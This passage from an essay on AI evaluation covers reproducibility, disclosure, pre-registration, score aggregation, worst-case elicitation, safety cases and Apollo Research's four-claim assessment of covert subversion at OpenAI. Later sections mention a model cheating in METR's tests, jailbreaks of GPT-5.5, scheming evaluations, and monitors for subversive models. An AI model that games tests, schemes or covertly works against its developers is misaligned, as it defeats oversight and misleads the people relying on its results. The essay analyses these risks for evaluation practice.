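The 94 disagreements are too few to show how often evaluators disagree in general, and people may be more likely to retest a score that looks wrong. Some of the 94 gaps could also exceed the 5% threshold by chance. If a model's true success rate is 83%, two tests that each use a different sample of 100 questions will differ by more than five points about 30% of the time. Using the same questions should reduce this random variation but may not eliminate it.

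*Evaluation Cards* doesn't independently confirm what Batzner and colleagues found about missing settings. It uses their database, and several people worked on both projects.

### Agreement on what to report

Evaluators who use the same format still have to agree on what information to provide. A group called Evals-Consensus tried to settle this with a public consultation and a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then answer again. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the resulting guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations around the world have signed a statement accompanying the guidance.

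A Delphi survey is a good way to keep the most senior person from dominating the discussion. But it measures what experts believe, and they may agree on a practice that nobody has tested. An experiment could provide better evidence. For example, researchers could give several teams the same results, include the recommended details for only some of them, and see which teams can reproduce the scores.

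When the network of government institutes met in San Diego in 2025, its members similarly agreed that evaluators should explain their methods well enough for others to repeat a test, report each evaluation separately, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They did not agree on how flexible report templates should be. A rigid template makes reports easier to compare, but it may have no place for an unusual test, and developers may learn to meet its requirements without providing useful evidence. A short compulsory core with room for additions would probably work best. The items in the hacking example could serve as that core, since they apply to almost any scored test.

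The San Diego meeting also left open what evaluators should keep secret.

### How much to disclose

Openness can help outsiders find mistakes and avoid paying for the same test twice. Batzner and colleagues demonstrated the first benefit by rerunning three small models on 14 benchmarks and comparing the answers with the official ones. On one reasoning benchmark, a model called Pythia had an official score of zero. Its published answers were empty, but in the new run the model produced answers, some of them correct. Someone who saw only the official score might have concluded that Pythia couldn't do the task.

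They also estimate that reproducing every result in the database would cost up to $368,000, or $1.60 for each of 230,000 results. The estimate rests on crude assumptions, such as 1,000 short questions per benchmark, and leaves out the extra cost of testing agents. But it shows why a small university team would want to reuse results.

Sharing results also creates a risk that people will misuse them and that models will train on published questions. A detailed account of a jailbreak adds to the risk of misuse because readers can follow it to repeat the jailbreak.

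The Canadian institute's answer in its guidance for ISED is selective disclosure. Evaluators should be as open as possible by default and adjust the detail to the audience. If an evaluator finds a prompt that makes a model give dangerous chemical instructions in 30 of 100 attempts, it might divide the information as follows:

- The public learns the model version, the number of attempts, the success rate and the general kind of weakness.
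- Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, also receive the prompt and transcripts so that they can repeat the test.
- The developer receives the details it needs to fix the weakness.

This arrangement is sensible, but it has two drawbacks. A university researcher outside the trusted group can't check the finding, even if they know more about chemistry than anyone inside it. A developer that receives every successful prompt could also train the model to refuse those prompts without making it much safer, so the evaluator should withhold a few to test the fix.

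Keeping some questions private also helps evaluators detect whether a model has trained on the public ones. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 300 questions, publishing 200 and withholding 100. A later model gets 80% of the public questions right and 65% of the private ones. The gap is 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the evaluator had withheld only 20 questions, the same gap would have an interval of about −7 to 37 and could plausibly be due to chance.

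The Canadian institute gives another reason to withhold a large share. A developer can use the published questions to generate many similar ones, and a model trained on them may do better on the private questions too. The gap between public and private scores would then shrink, even though the test no longer measured how the model handles unfamiliar problems.

Secrecy does the most damage when evaluators withhold their method as well as their questions. Batzner and colleagues imagine a third person submitting an MMLU score for LLaMA 65B without naming the harness. The database would accept the score with a warning, but anyone comparing results by harness would have to leave it out. If the new score were 55, nobody could tell whether it was a good result on one harness or a bad one on the other. Anyone who wanted to know would have to rerun the test, so publishing the score would not have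 saved any work.

An evaluator can usually avoid this even when the subject is dangerous. The harness version, token limit, number of questions and scoring rule of a biology test reveal very little about how to make a pathogen. An evaluator who withholds them should have to give a specific reason. Jailbreaks are harder to report because the method is often the dangerous part, so outsiders may have to rely on a trusted body that has repeated the attack.

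### Results that nobody publishes

*Evaluation Cards* can flag a missing detail in a reported evaluation, such as the sampling temperature, but no reporting format can reveal an evaluation that nobody reported.

Unpublished results matter most when people decide what to publish based on what they found. Suppose 20 teams test a harmless model for a dangerous capability, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one team raises an alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). If the teams that find no problem don't publish, readers may see one alarming paper and never learn about the other 19 results.

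Developers have the opposite incentive. A company that tries five versions of a safety test can publish the one on which its model looks best. A reader who combined the published results would make errors in both directions, and these might not cancel out. I know of no study that measures how often either happens in AI evaluation.

Pre-registration would make such gaps visible if teams filed dated plans stating the question, the method and the result that would count as a finding. If a team later published nothing, others would at least know that it had planned the test and could ask what happened. Readers would also notice if the team changed its threshold after seeing the score.

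*PREP-Eval v1.0* is a protocol for pre-registering and reporting AI evaluations. Under it, a team may revise its goals after early analysis but should be open about its reasons. This flexibility is important because nobody can write the best prompt in advance. But a team can still commit to a budget for improving prompts, a set of questions it won't use until the end, and a rule for when to stop.

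Pre-registration seems rare. Reuel and colleagues found no link to a pre-registered plan for any of the 635 benchmarks they examined. This is weak evidence, because their software relies on existing sources that may have nowhere to record such a link.

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities may not want to announce what they are looking for. They could file their test plans privately with a government institute and publish only the date and general subject of each. This would also work for an evaluator inside a company, working under an agreement that may let the company redact the final report. The public might never see the details, but it would know that a result was due.

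## Combining scores from different evaluators

When evaluators publish enough detail for others to compare their results, readers soon want those results combined into one score, ranking or conclusion, which is called aggregation. People combine scores with three aims, and a method that suits one aim can give a badly wrong answer for another.

| Aim | Typical question | What to report |
|---|---|---|
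| Estimate one quantity | How often does this model answer such questions correctly? | An average, with its uncertainty |
| Rank models | Which of these models should we buy? | A ranking or a shortlist |
| Find the worst case | What could a determined attacker do with this model? | The highest result that somebody has confirmed |

### Averaging two scores for one model

The usual way to combine estimates of one quantity is the inverse-variance mean, which gives more weight to more precise results. If evaluator i reports a score yᵢ with standard error sᵢ, its weight is wᵢ = 1/sᵢ². Then:

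- pooled score = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ
- standard error of the pooled score = 1/√Σwᵢ

The formula assumes that the evaluators measured the same thing and that their errors are independent, so that any gap between their scores is due to chance.

In the 2024 pilot, Llama 3.1 scored 73.3 ± 0.4 on the reading test SQuAD 2.0 with the British institute's prompt and 82.7 ± 0.3 with the American one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes doesn't explain what ± means. If it means one standard error, the inverse-variance weights are 1/0.4² = 6.25 and 1/0.3² = 11.11, and the pooled score is (6.25 × 73.3 + 11.11 × 82.7)/17.36, or about 79.3, with a standard error of 1/√17.36, or about 0.24.

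The combined score of 79.3 looks more precise than either original score, but neither institute's prompt produced it. The 9.4-point gap between the original scores is about 19 times its standard error of 0.5, so chance can't explain it, and the formula's main assumption is false. The second assumption is also doubtful. If both institutes used the same questions, an unusually easy set would have raised both scores, and combining them would reduce the error by less than the formula implies.

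A random-effects mean drops the assumption that there is one true score. It supposes that each evaluator's method has its own true score, and that these vary around an average with variance τ². With two evaluators, a common estimate of τ² is half of what remains after subtracting the two squared standard errors from the squared gap:

τ² = (9.4² − 0.4² − 0.3²)/2 = 44.1

The square root, τ, is about 6.6 points. Each weight is now 1/(sᵢ² + τ²). Because τ² is much larger than either squared error, the two scores get almost equal weight. The weighted mean is about 78.0, with a standard error of 4.7.

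The second answer is better because its uncertainty reflects the disagreement. It estimates the average score across the kinds of prompt that evaluators like these two might write. But two results are too few to show how much scores vary across such prompts. The calculation infers τ from the single gap between the two results, and a 95% confidence interval for τ runs from about 3 points to more than 200 on a 100-point test.

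The usual interval for the mean, 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from 69 to 87, but it is this narrow only because it treats τ as known. A standard correction for having just two results widens it to between 18 and 138, which is too wide to be useful. Two scores are also too few to identify which difference in method caused the gap, since the American institute both wrote more detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

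Adding Singapore's score of 77.5 helps a little. The network gives no error for it, so it can't be weighted by inverse variance, but it can be included in a plain average. The three scores average 77.8, with a 95% interval of about 66 to 90 based on their spread alone. Listing the three scores beside the three prompts would be more useful than averaging them.

Averaging works better for GSM8K, the pilot's maths test. After the institutes had fixed their software, the model scored 94.8 ± 0.6 in the British institute's test and 96.4 ± 0.5 in the American institute's. On the same reading of ±, the inverse-variance mean is 95.7 ± 0.4 and the random-effects mean is 95.6 ± 0.8. Both means are within a point of each institute's score, so a reader loses little by using either. The institutes had also been trying to measure the same thing in the same way, unlike with SQuAD. Evaluators should therefore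 look for the cause of a difference between their scores before averaging them.

### Rankings that go round in a circle

Evaluators who use different tests can't sensibly average their scores, but each can still rank the models. Combining the rankings doesn't require a common scale, but it can fail to produce a consistent overall order even with only three evaluators and three models.

| | Best | Second | Third |
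|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | A | B | C |
| Evaluator 2 | B | C | A |
| Evaluator 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three evaluators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each evaluator's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in voting.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a circular ranking, from comparing language models on three measurements. On a set of formal logic questions, GPT-4 was the most accurate model, Qwen1.5 was the fastest and GPT-3.5 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measurements, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The paper reports at least one such circle in 51 of the 57 subjects searched. Circles could still be rare for any given trio of models, because the search covered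 more than 20 models, which form over a thousand trios.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. In terms of evaluators and models, his theorem says that with at least two evaluators and three models, no rule for combining rankings can do all of the following:

1. Accept every possible combination of rankings and always produce one coherent ranking, with ties allowed.
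2. Rank A above B whenever every evaluator does.
3. Decide between A and B using only how the evaluators rank those two, so that a third model can't affect the result.
4. Avoid having one evaluator whose preferences always prevail.

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible set of rankings, but it may still be possible to combine a particular set. If the evaluators mostly agree, for example, a majority vote may satisfy every condition. The theorem also concerns complete rankings, but a buyer may need only the best model or a shortlist.

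The theorem also does not apply to methods that use the scores themselves. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes these methods from those that use only rankings, treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. An average uses the size of each gap between models, which a ranking discards, so the result depends on whether a ten-point gap means the same on every test.

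Noise in one test can change which model has the higher average, as an invented example shows. Model A gets 80% on a yes-or-no test and 60% on a second test, while Model B gets 70% and 68%. A leads on average, by 70 to 69. Then coin flips replace the answer key for a random half of the first test. Both models should get about half of those questions right, so A's score on that test falls to about 65% and B's to about 60%. A is still ahead on the first test, but B now leads on average, by about 64 to 62.5. The noise halved the gap between the models on the first test, which reduced that test's influence on the ranking.

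### Diverse tests and stable rankings

Many leaderboards use a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. A win rate always produces a ranking, but it breaks Arrow's third condition. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with three models and nine tasks:

- On four tasks, the order is Model 1, Model 2, Model 3.
- On three tasks, it is Model 2, Model 3, Model 1.
- On two tasks, it is Model 3, Model 1, Model 2.

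Models 1 and 2 each win ten comparisons, so they tie. A fourth model is then added. Model 2 beats it on all nine tasks and Model 1 beats it on only six, so Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, even though the original three models are still in the same order on every task. (The paper gives 17 wins for Model 1, an error that doesn't change the order.)

Adding a model to a combined ranking can change the order of the models already in it, even well-known ones. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on history questions by averaging their ranks for accuracy, speed and answer length. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

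Zhang and Hardt measured the problem on seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that use win rates. They compared each benchmark's diversity with its sensitivity. Diversity is how much the ranking of models varies across a benchmark's tasks. Sensitivity is how much an irrelevant change can alter the final ranking. The changes were noise in the answer keys or the addition of lower-ranked models, and they used an algorithm to search for the most disruptive change in each case.

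More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and the number of model pairs that changed order was 0.96 across benchmarks that average scores and 0.61 across those that use win rates. The Open LLM Leaderboard had very diverse tasks, and noise in its answer keys could move one model 86% of the way along the ranking. GLUE, a set of similar language tasks, was much less diverse and had far fewer pairs change order.

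These are worst cases, and some are extreme. The search could replace up to about 99% of a task's answers with random ones, which no competent evaluator would do by accident. But even when it had to keep half of every task's answers intact, it could move a model 45% of the way along the Open LLM Leaderboard. A buyer choosing between neighbouring models should therefore give their order little weight.

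This trade-off is a problem when evaluators divide the work, with one testing biology, another cyber skills and a third persuasion because these are different abilities. If their rankings agree, the separate tests have revealed little about which model is best at what. If they disagree, any overall ranking depends heavily on the method used to combine them. It is then safer to publish the three rankings separately, so that a reader who cares mainly about cyberattacks can use the cyber ranking.

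### When rankings can be combined

Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's first condition asks for too much. A method needn't cope with every conceivable combination of rankings if real ones follow patterns. They identify three patterns under which a majority vote is coherent and unaffected by adding other models, although the first two also need an odd number of voters:

- **Single-peaked rankings:** the models fit along one line, such as small to large, and each voter has a favourite point and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
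- **Group-separable rankings:** any set of three or more models splits into two groups, and every voter places one group entirely above or below the other, though voters may differ about which group is better.
- **Nearly identical rankings:** any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

They tested these conditions on 83 sets of models and 57 subjects. With three slightly different measures of accuracy as the voters, a majority vote was coherent every time. With one measure each of accuracy, speed and length, it was coherent in 81% of cases. This partly supports Zhang and Hardt, because rankings combine most reliably when the voters are measures of almost the same thing. Still, 81% is much better than one might expect from Arrow's theorem alone.

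A coherent ranking may not be useful. On questions about ageing, a majority vote ranked an older version of GPT-4 first, GPT-3.5 second and a newer version of GPT-4 last. The newer GPT-4 was the most accurate of the three but lost on both speed and length, so the ranking would have been a poor guide for someone who mainly wanted correct answers.

When majority preferences form a cycle, the paper suggests a fallback. Evaluators first check whether one model beats every other. If none does, they find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and publish that group as a shortlist. On a second collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a coherent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. Of the other 19, 18 gave a shortlist smaller than the full set of models. Evaluators could adopt this procedure easily, since it needs only their rankings.

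Chance in which questions are sampled can also change a ranking. When Gordienko and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the original questions, the winner stayed the same in 87% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 76%. An evaluator who publishes a ranking should therefore report how often each position stays the same under such resampling.

### Putting different tests on one scale

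All these methods need several results for the same AI models, and Reuel and colleagues found that such results are scarce. A statistical model can work around this scarcity by linking tests that share only some AI models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method adapts item response theory, which exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the index. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its staff are co-authors, but according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, Epoch has full rights over the index.

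Each AI model has a capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21, so the same increase takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near that difficulty more clearly, while WeirdML covers a wider range of capability.

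Models that have taken more than one test reveal how hard the tests are relative to each other. In Epoch AI's data, a version of GPT-5 mini scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, a school maths competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. To keep the arithmetic simple, let both tests have a slope of 1:

1. A score of 78% puts the model's capability ln(0.78/0.22) = 1.27 units above the difficulty of the mock AIME.
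2. A score of 19% puts it ln(0.81/0.19) = 1.45 units below the difficulty of FrontierMath.
3. FrontierMath is therefore 2.72 units harder.
4. A second model has taken only FrontierMath and scored 50%, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
5. Its expected score on the mock AIME is 1/(1 + e^(−2.72)), or about 94%, although nobody has given it that test.

In practice, the slopes are also unknown, so the method estimates everything at once and needs many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Epoch now uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four informative scores for each model. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150, and gives every other model a 90% interval relative to those two.

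Two government institutes could use the same approach while keeping their biology questions secret. They would only need to test several of the same models and exchange the scores. If the two tests rank those models very differently, they probably measure different abilities and don't belong on one scale.

However, a few shared models link two sets of scores only loosely. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic used its own version of the index to assess the risks of Claude Mythos Preview. It added hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data. The companion notes, *Epoch AI*, explain that too few results connect the two sets for Anthropic's figures to be directly comparable with Epoch's.

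### How far one number can go

The index assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false but defend it as a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted model explained about 71% of the variation on average. Its errors followed a pattern, with Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Epoch's Greg Burnham analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension, strength at coding combined with weakness at vision and maths, which he called "Claudiness".

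Epoch AI's general index hides models' specialisation in particular subjects. Epoch has partly addressed this by publishing separate indices for software engineering, maths and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the software and maths indices keep each test's difficulty and slope from the general index, but estimate a model's capability only from tests in the relevant subject. Because the difficulties still come from the general index's one-dimensional model, some of that model's error carries over.

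The scores that go into the index also limit it. Many come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. Random differences would mostly add noise, but if developers consistently use better harnesses for their own models than outsiders do, or publish only their best results, some models' figures will be too high, and the published interval won't show it. Epoch AI's *FAQ* mentions selective reporting as a risk, which Epoch reduces by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards that report every result. Weighting is also a problem, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any new evidence.

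Two careful composite indexes can rank the same models differently. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index but trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* put Fable at the top of the Artificial Analysis index with a score of 65. The indexes combine scores in different ways, so they can disagree without either being wrong. Together, the results suggest that the two models are close, and a buyer should choose between them by testing both on the intended task.

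The index is more useful for tracking change across many models and years. Single benchmarks work poorly for this because models soon score near the maximum. Epoch AI found that the most capable models had gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason step by step before answering. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months.

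Detecting a sudden change in the speed of progress is harder. Ho and colleagues simulated histories in which progress never accelerated, and their method wrongly detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of them. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

### When the highest score should count most

When the question is whether a model can do something dangerous, a result from strong elicitation should count for more than the average of all the results. The average is the wrong summary because one valid success shows that the capability exists, while even many failures show only that the testers didn't draw it out.

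In a hypothetical case, three evaluators test whether a model can break into a simulated company network. Each makes 50 attempts, but some prepare much more than others.

| Evaluator | Elicitation | Successes in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A standard prompt | 1 (2%) |
| 2 | One day improving the prompt | 3 (6%) |
| 3 | Two weeks' work and specialised tools | 30 (60%) |

The plain average is about 23%. The inverse-variance mean is only 6%, because a success rate close to zero has a small standard error and so gets more weight. The evaluator who made the least effort gets 70% of the weight, and the one who made the most gets less than 6%. A security team that relied on the 6% figure would expect attacks to nearly always fail, but an attacker with two weeks to spare could expect to succeed more than half the time.

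Failures provide some evidence. If an evaluator gets no successes in 100 independent attempts, the true success rate with that set-up is probably below about 3%. But an attacker who succeeds 3% of the time and tries 50 times has a 78% chance of at least one success. The 3% limit also applies only to that prompt, those tools and that amount of computation. Failures are more informative when skilled teams have tried hard by several different methods, particularly if they don't all tend to miss the same things.

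For safeguards, the worst case is the most successful attack, so averaging one breach with several successful defences would make no sense. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then changed the safeguards. Transformer reported OpenAI's claim that outside testers organised by OpenAI had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. AISI's result proves that the earlier version was vulnerable. The later tests suggest that OpenAI fixed the known vulnerabilities, but they can't show that AISI would fail to find new ones.

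### What if the highest score is a mistake?

The main objection to this rule is that the highest score is the most likely to be wrong. A bug may have marked failures as successes, or the model may have seen the answers in training. It may also have cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests.

Luck pushes the highest score up even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 20 evaluators use the same method on a model whose true success rate is 30%, and each makes 50 attempts. The standard error of each result is 6.5 percentage points, and the highest of the 20 will be about 42% on average. With more evaluators, the highest score would tend to be higher, even though the model is no more dangerous.

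The remedy is to replicate the highest result before relying on it. A second team should first use the exact original set-up, because a weaker attempt could fail for lack of effort. It should also write new tasks of the same kind and read the transcripts for cheating. If the model had memorised the answers, its score should fall on the new tasks. The replication's score is the one to use, because nobody selected it for being high. For the 20 evaluators, it would probably be near 30%.

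Replication takes time, but easy precautions, such as closer monitoring, can start before it is finished. A single success can confirm a capability if experts can check it directly. For example, if a model produces an attack on a piece of software, someone can show that it works by running it on a test machine, without further statistics.

Another objection is that the best-elicited result may exaggerate the danger, because few attackers have an expert team and two weeks to spend. It therefore makes sense to match the result to the attacker. For a lone criminal using the public product, the relevant figure is the highest confirmed result obtained with a similar budget and ordinary access. For a state that might steal the model, it is the highest confirmed result from any method, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. If evaluators record how much effort went into each result,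 a report can include both figures.

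## From separate findings to a judgement that people can act on

Even the best estimate of what an attacker could do with a model doesn't cover how many such attackers exist, how often they would try or how much damage they would cause. A risk judgement is a conclusion about how likely and how serious a harm is, based on evaluation results and other evidence. Someone has to make that judgement before anyone can sensibly release, buy, insure or restrict a model.

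No formula for pooling scores will produce a risk judgement, because the findings measure different things. In a hypothetical case, one evaluator finds that a model completes 60% of hacking tasks with its safeguards off, and another finds that the safeguards block 97% of harmful requests. Averaging these figures would be meaningless, and to connect them somebody needs to know how many attempts an attacker gets, which neither evaluator measured. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one past the safeguards. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the chance is 14%.

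Arithmetic is useful here once somebody has built a risk model that describes how the facts fit together. Building one requires knowledge of attackers and products as well as test results.

Findings about a model's abilities don't necessarily predict its effects. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, cites a randomised trial by METR in which software developers took longer over their tasks when they used AI tools, contrary to expectations. Evaluators can accurately find that a product scores highly on a coding benchmark and also that it slows programmers down.

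### Arguing from findings to a conclusion

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil industries have used them for decades. The writer states a main claim, splits it into sub-claims that would together establish it, and gives evidence for each. Different parties can then take responsibility for different sub-claims.

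A developer might make the top claim that releasing a model will not substantially help novices to make biological weapons. The work could be divided like this:

| Sub-claim | Who could support it |
|---|---|
| 1. The risk model covers the main routes a novice could take | A government institute with information about attackers |
| 2. The model gives novices little help even without safeguards | A third-party evaluator that runs an uplift study |
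| 3. The safeguards stop nearly all attempts to get such help | An institute's or evaluator's team of attackers |
| 4. The version on sale has the safeguards that were tested | An auditor who checks the developer's records |

The argument holds only if the first sub-claim is true and either the second is true or the third and fourth both are. If their chances of being true are 90%, 50%, 80% and 95%, and they are independent, the third and fourth, which concern safeguards, are both true with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. The chance that either the second is true or the third and fourth both are is 1 − 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.88, so the whole argument holds with probability 0.90 × 0.88, or about 79%. Without the safeguards sub-claims, the figure would be 45%. Better testing of the model could not raise it above 90%, because the risk model might have missed a route to harm.

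These percentages are guesses, as they would be in a real assessment. The structure is more useful than the total because it shows which findings matter and where one is missing. A list of test results would probably not show that nobody had checked the fourth sub-claim.

However, people write safety cases to support a conclusion they already favour. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. A manufacturer, a defence ministry team and an independent adviser had split the work, and the adviser signed off without reading the manufacturer's reports. Dividing a safety case among several parties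 therefore helps only if each party tries to prove its own part wrong and somebody checks how the parts fit together.

### Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

Apollo Research's assignment at OpenAI is a good public example of a conclusion split into sub-claims. The top claim is roughly that OpenAI's models are not covertly working against their developers. The remit that Zvi reproduces sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

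1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit it.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff used them.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the same four points as open questions, such as whether training incentivises subversion. This wording is safer because when a team finds too little evidence to settle a question, it stays open, but readers may take an unrefuted claim as confirmed.

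The second and third claims depend partly on the fourth, so the four do not carry equal weight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model attempts subversion during internal use, and that a harmless model never sets off an alarm. If monitors would catch 90% of subversive models, a record with no alarms reduces the chance to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.90), or about 1%. The chance falls only to about 5% if monitors would catch half, and stays at 10% if they would catch none.

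If the first claim failed, that would be only a warning, since models don't always learn everything that training rewards. OpenAI would then have reason to test the model much harder and perhaps to retrain it. If the second claim failed, the next step would be to ask how closely the test resembled real use. If the third failed, that would be much more serious, because a confirmed attempt during internal use makes the top claim false however well the model did in tests. Catching that attempt would show that monitoring sometimes works, but not whether it had missed other attempts.

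A claim that nobody can check is harder to deal with, and Apollo may already face this problem. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Researchers at the safety group Nightingale thought the limits could prevent a definitive finding. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (Elbadil, 2026) reports that an OpenAI technical employee called Roon replied that this part was the entire training run of a frontier model.

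If Roon is right, Apollo may be able to assess the first claim thoroughly for one important model. But training records can't show what models did later, when employees used them. The third claim would remain unchecked on either account.

Buck describes two ways to treat missing evidence, each with a drawback. An assessor can give bad marks for it, which removes the reward for secrecy. But people with inside knowledge may then dismiss the assessment, as some Google DeepMind staff did when the website AI Lab Watch marked Google down on security for disclosing little. Or the assessor can make a best guess, but then a company that is doing worse than the assessor would guess gains by staying silent.

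Separating the finding from the decision helps. Apollo's agreement lets it explain the limits of its work, so it can report that it could not assess a claim. Whoever decides on release can then follow the rule that an unchecked claim doesn't count in favour of release. If the fourth claim remained unchecked, for example, OpenAI could limit what its internal agents can change or access, so that undetected subversion would do less damage.

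### When a majority contradicts itself

Evaluators may check the same claims and still disagree, and settling the disagreement by vote can produce a contradiction. For example, three evaluators might consider whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack and whether its safeguards fail, all accepting that there is a risk if and only if both are true.

| | Model is capable | Safeguards fail | There is a risk |
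|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator's views are consistent, yet most evaluators hold that the model is capable, most hold that the safeguards fail, and most hold that there is no risk. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had found it earlier in courts, where most judges may agree that there was a contract and most may agree that the defendant broke it, yet most rule for the defendant.

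List and Pettit proved in 2002 that changing the voting rule cannot fully solve the problem. For questions linked in this way, no method can accept every consistent set of individual judgements, always return a complete and consistent set, and treat all evaluators equally and all questions alike. Their theorem resembles Arrow's theorem about rankings, but it concerns judgements about connected claims.

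If the group votes on the premises, it gives up the last condition, because it votes on capability and safeguards and then deduces the answer about risk. In the example, it concludes that there is a risk. This method lets the group give consistent reasons, and a developer can see what to fix. If the group votes only on the conclusion, it finds no risk and has no agreed reason, since the two "no" votes rest on opposite views of the model.

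The two methods also make different mistakes. If three evaluators are each right about any given premise 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about that premise 89.6% of the time.

| True situation | Chance that a vote on premises finds a risk | Chance that a vote on the conclusion finds a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Capable, and safeguards fail | 80% | 70% |
| Capable, but safeguards hold | 9% | 7% |

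On these figures, voting on premises catches more real dangers but raises a few more false alarms, which is usually worthwhile when the harm is severe. But the result can depend on who writes the list of premises. The writer could split "safeguards fail" into two premises, "the filter fails" and "the monitor fails". Most evaluators might accept each of these even though most deny that both are true. When a risk requires every premise to hold, splitting a premise in this way can turn a finding of no risk into a finding of risk, but never the reverse.

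The third option is to publish the disagreement. This doesn't provide a complete answer, but it shows readers that Evaluators 2 and 3 have different reasons for their confidence. That is often the most useful thing to know, because someone can then investigate why the evaluators disagree. Evaluator 1 may have a transcript of a successful attack that Evaluator 3 hasn't seen, in which case no vote on capability is needed. Or Evaluator 3 may have spent a month on safeguards and only an afternoon on capability. It would then make sense to give each evaluator more say on the subject it tested best, even though this means no longer treating them equally.

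Publishing the disagreement is best when there is time to resolve it. If a decision is due tomorrow, voting on each premise is a reasonable fallback, provided the parties fixed the list of premises before seeing the results.

### Who combines findings now

Usually the developer combines the findings. When developers release a model, they publish a system card describing its tests and safeguards, and some also publish risk reports in which they argue for a conclusion about danger. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. The developer usually chooses those claims and decides how prominently to report each outside result.

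Outside results can also be narrower than they sound. In its work for the GPT-5.6 Sol system card, summarised in *Scheming research*, Apollo Research found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the baselines it tested, which included recent OpenAI models. This comparison doesn't establish that the risk is low. If each new model were 20% riskier than the last, and evaluators considered 20% too small to be substantial, the tenth successor would be about six times as risky as the original, even though no comparison between one model and the next would have shown a substantial increase.

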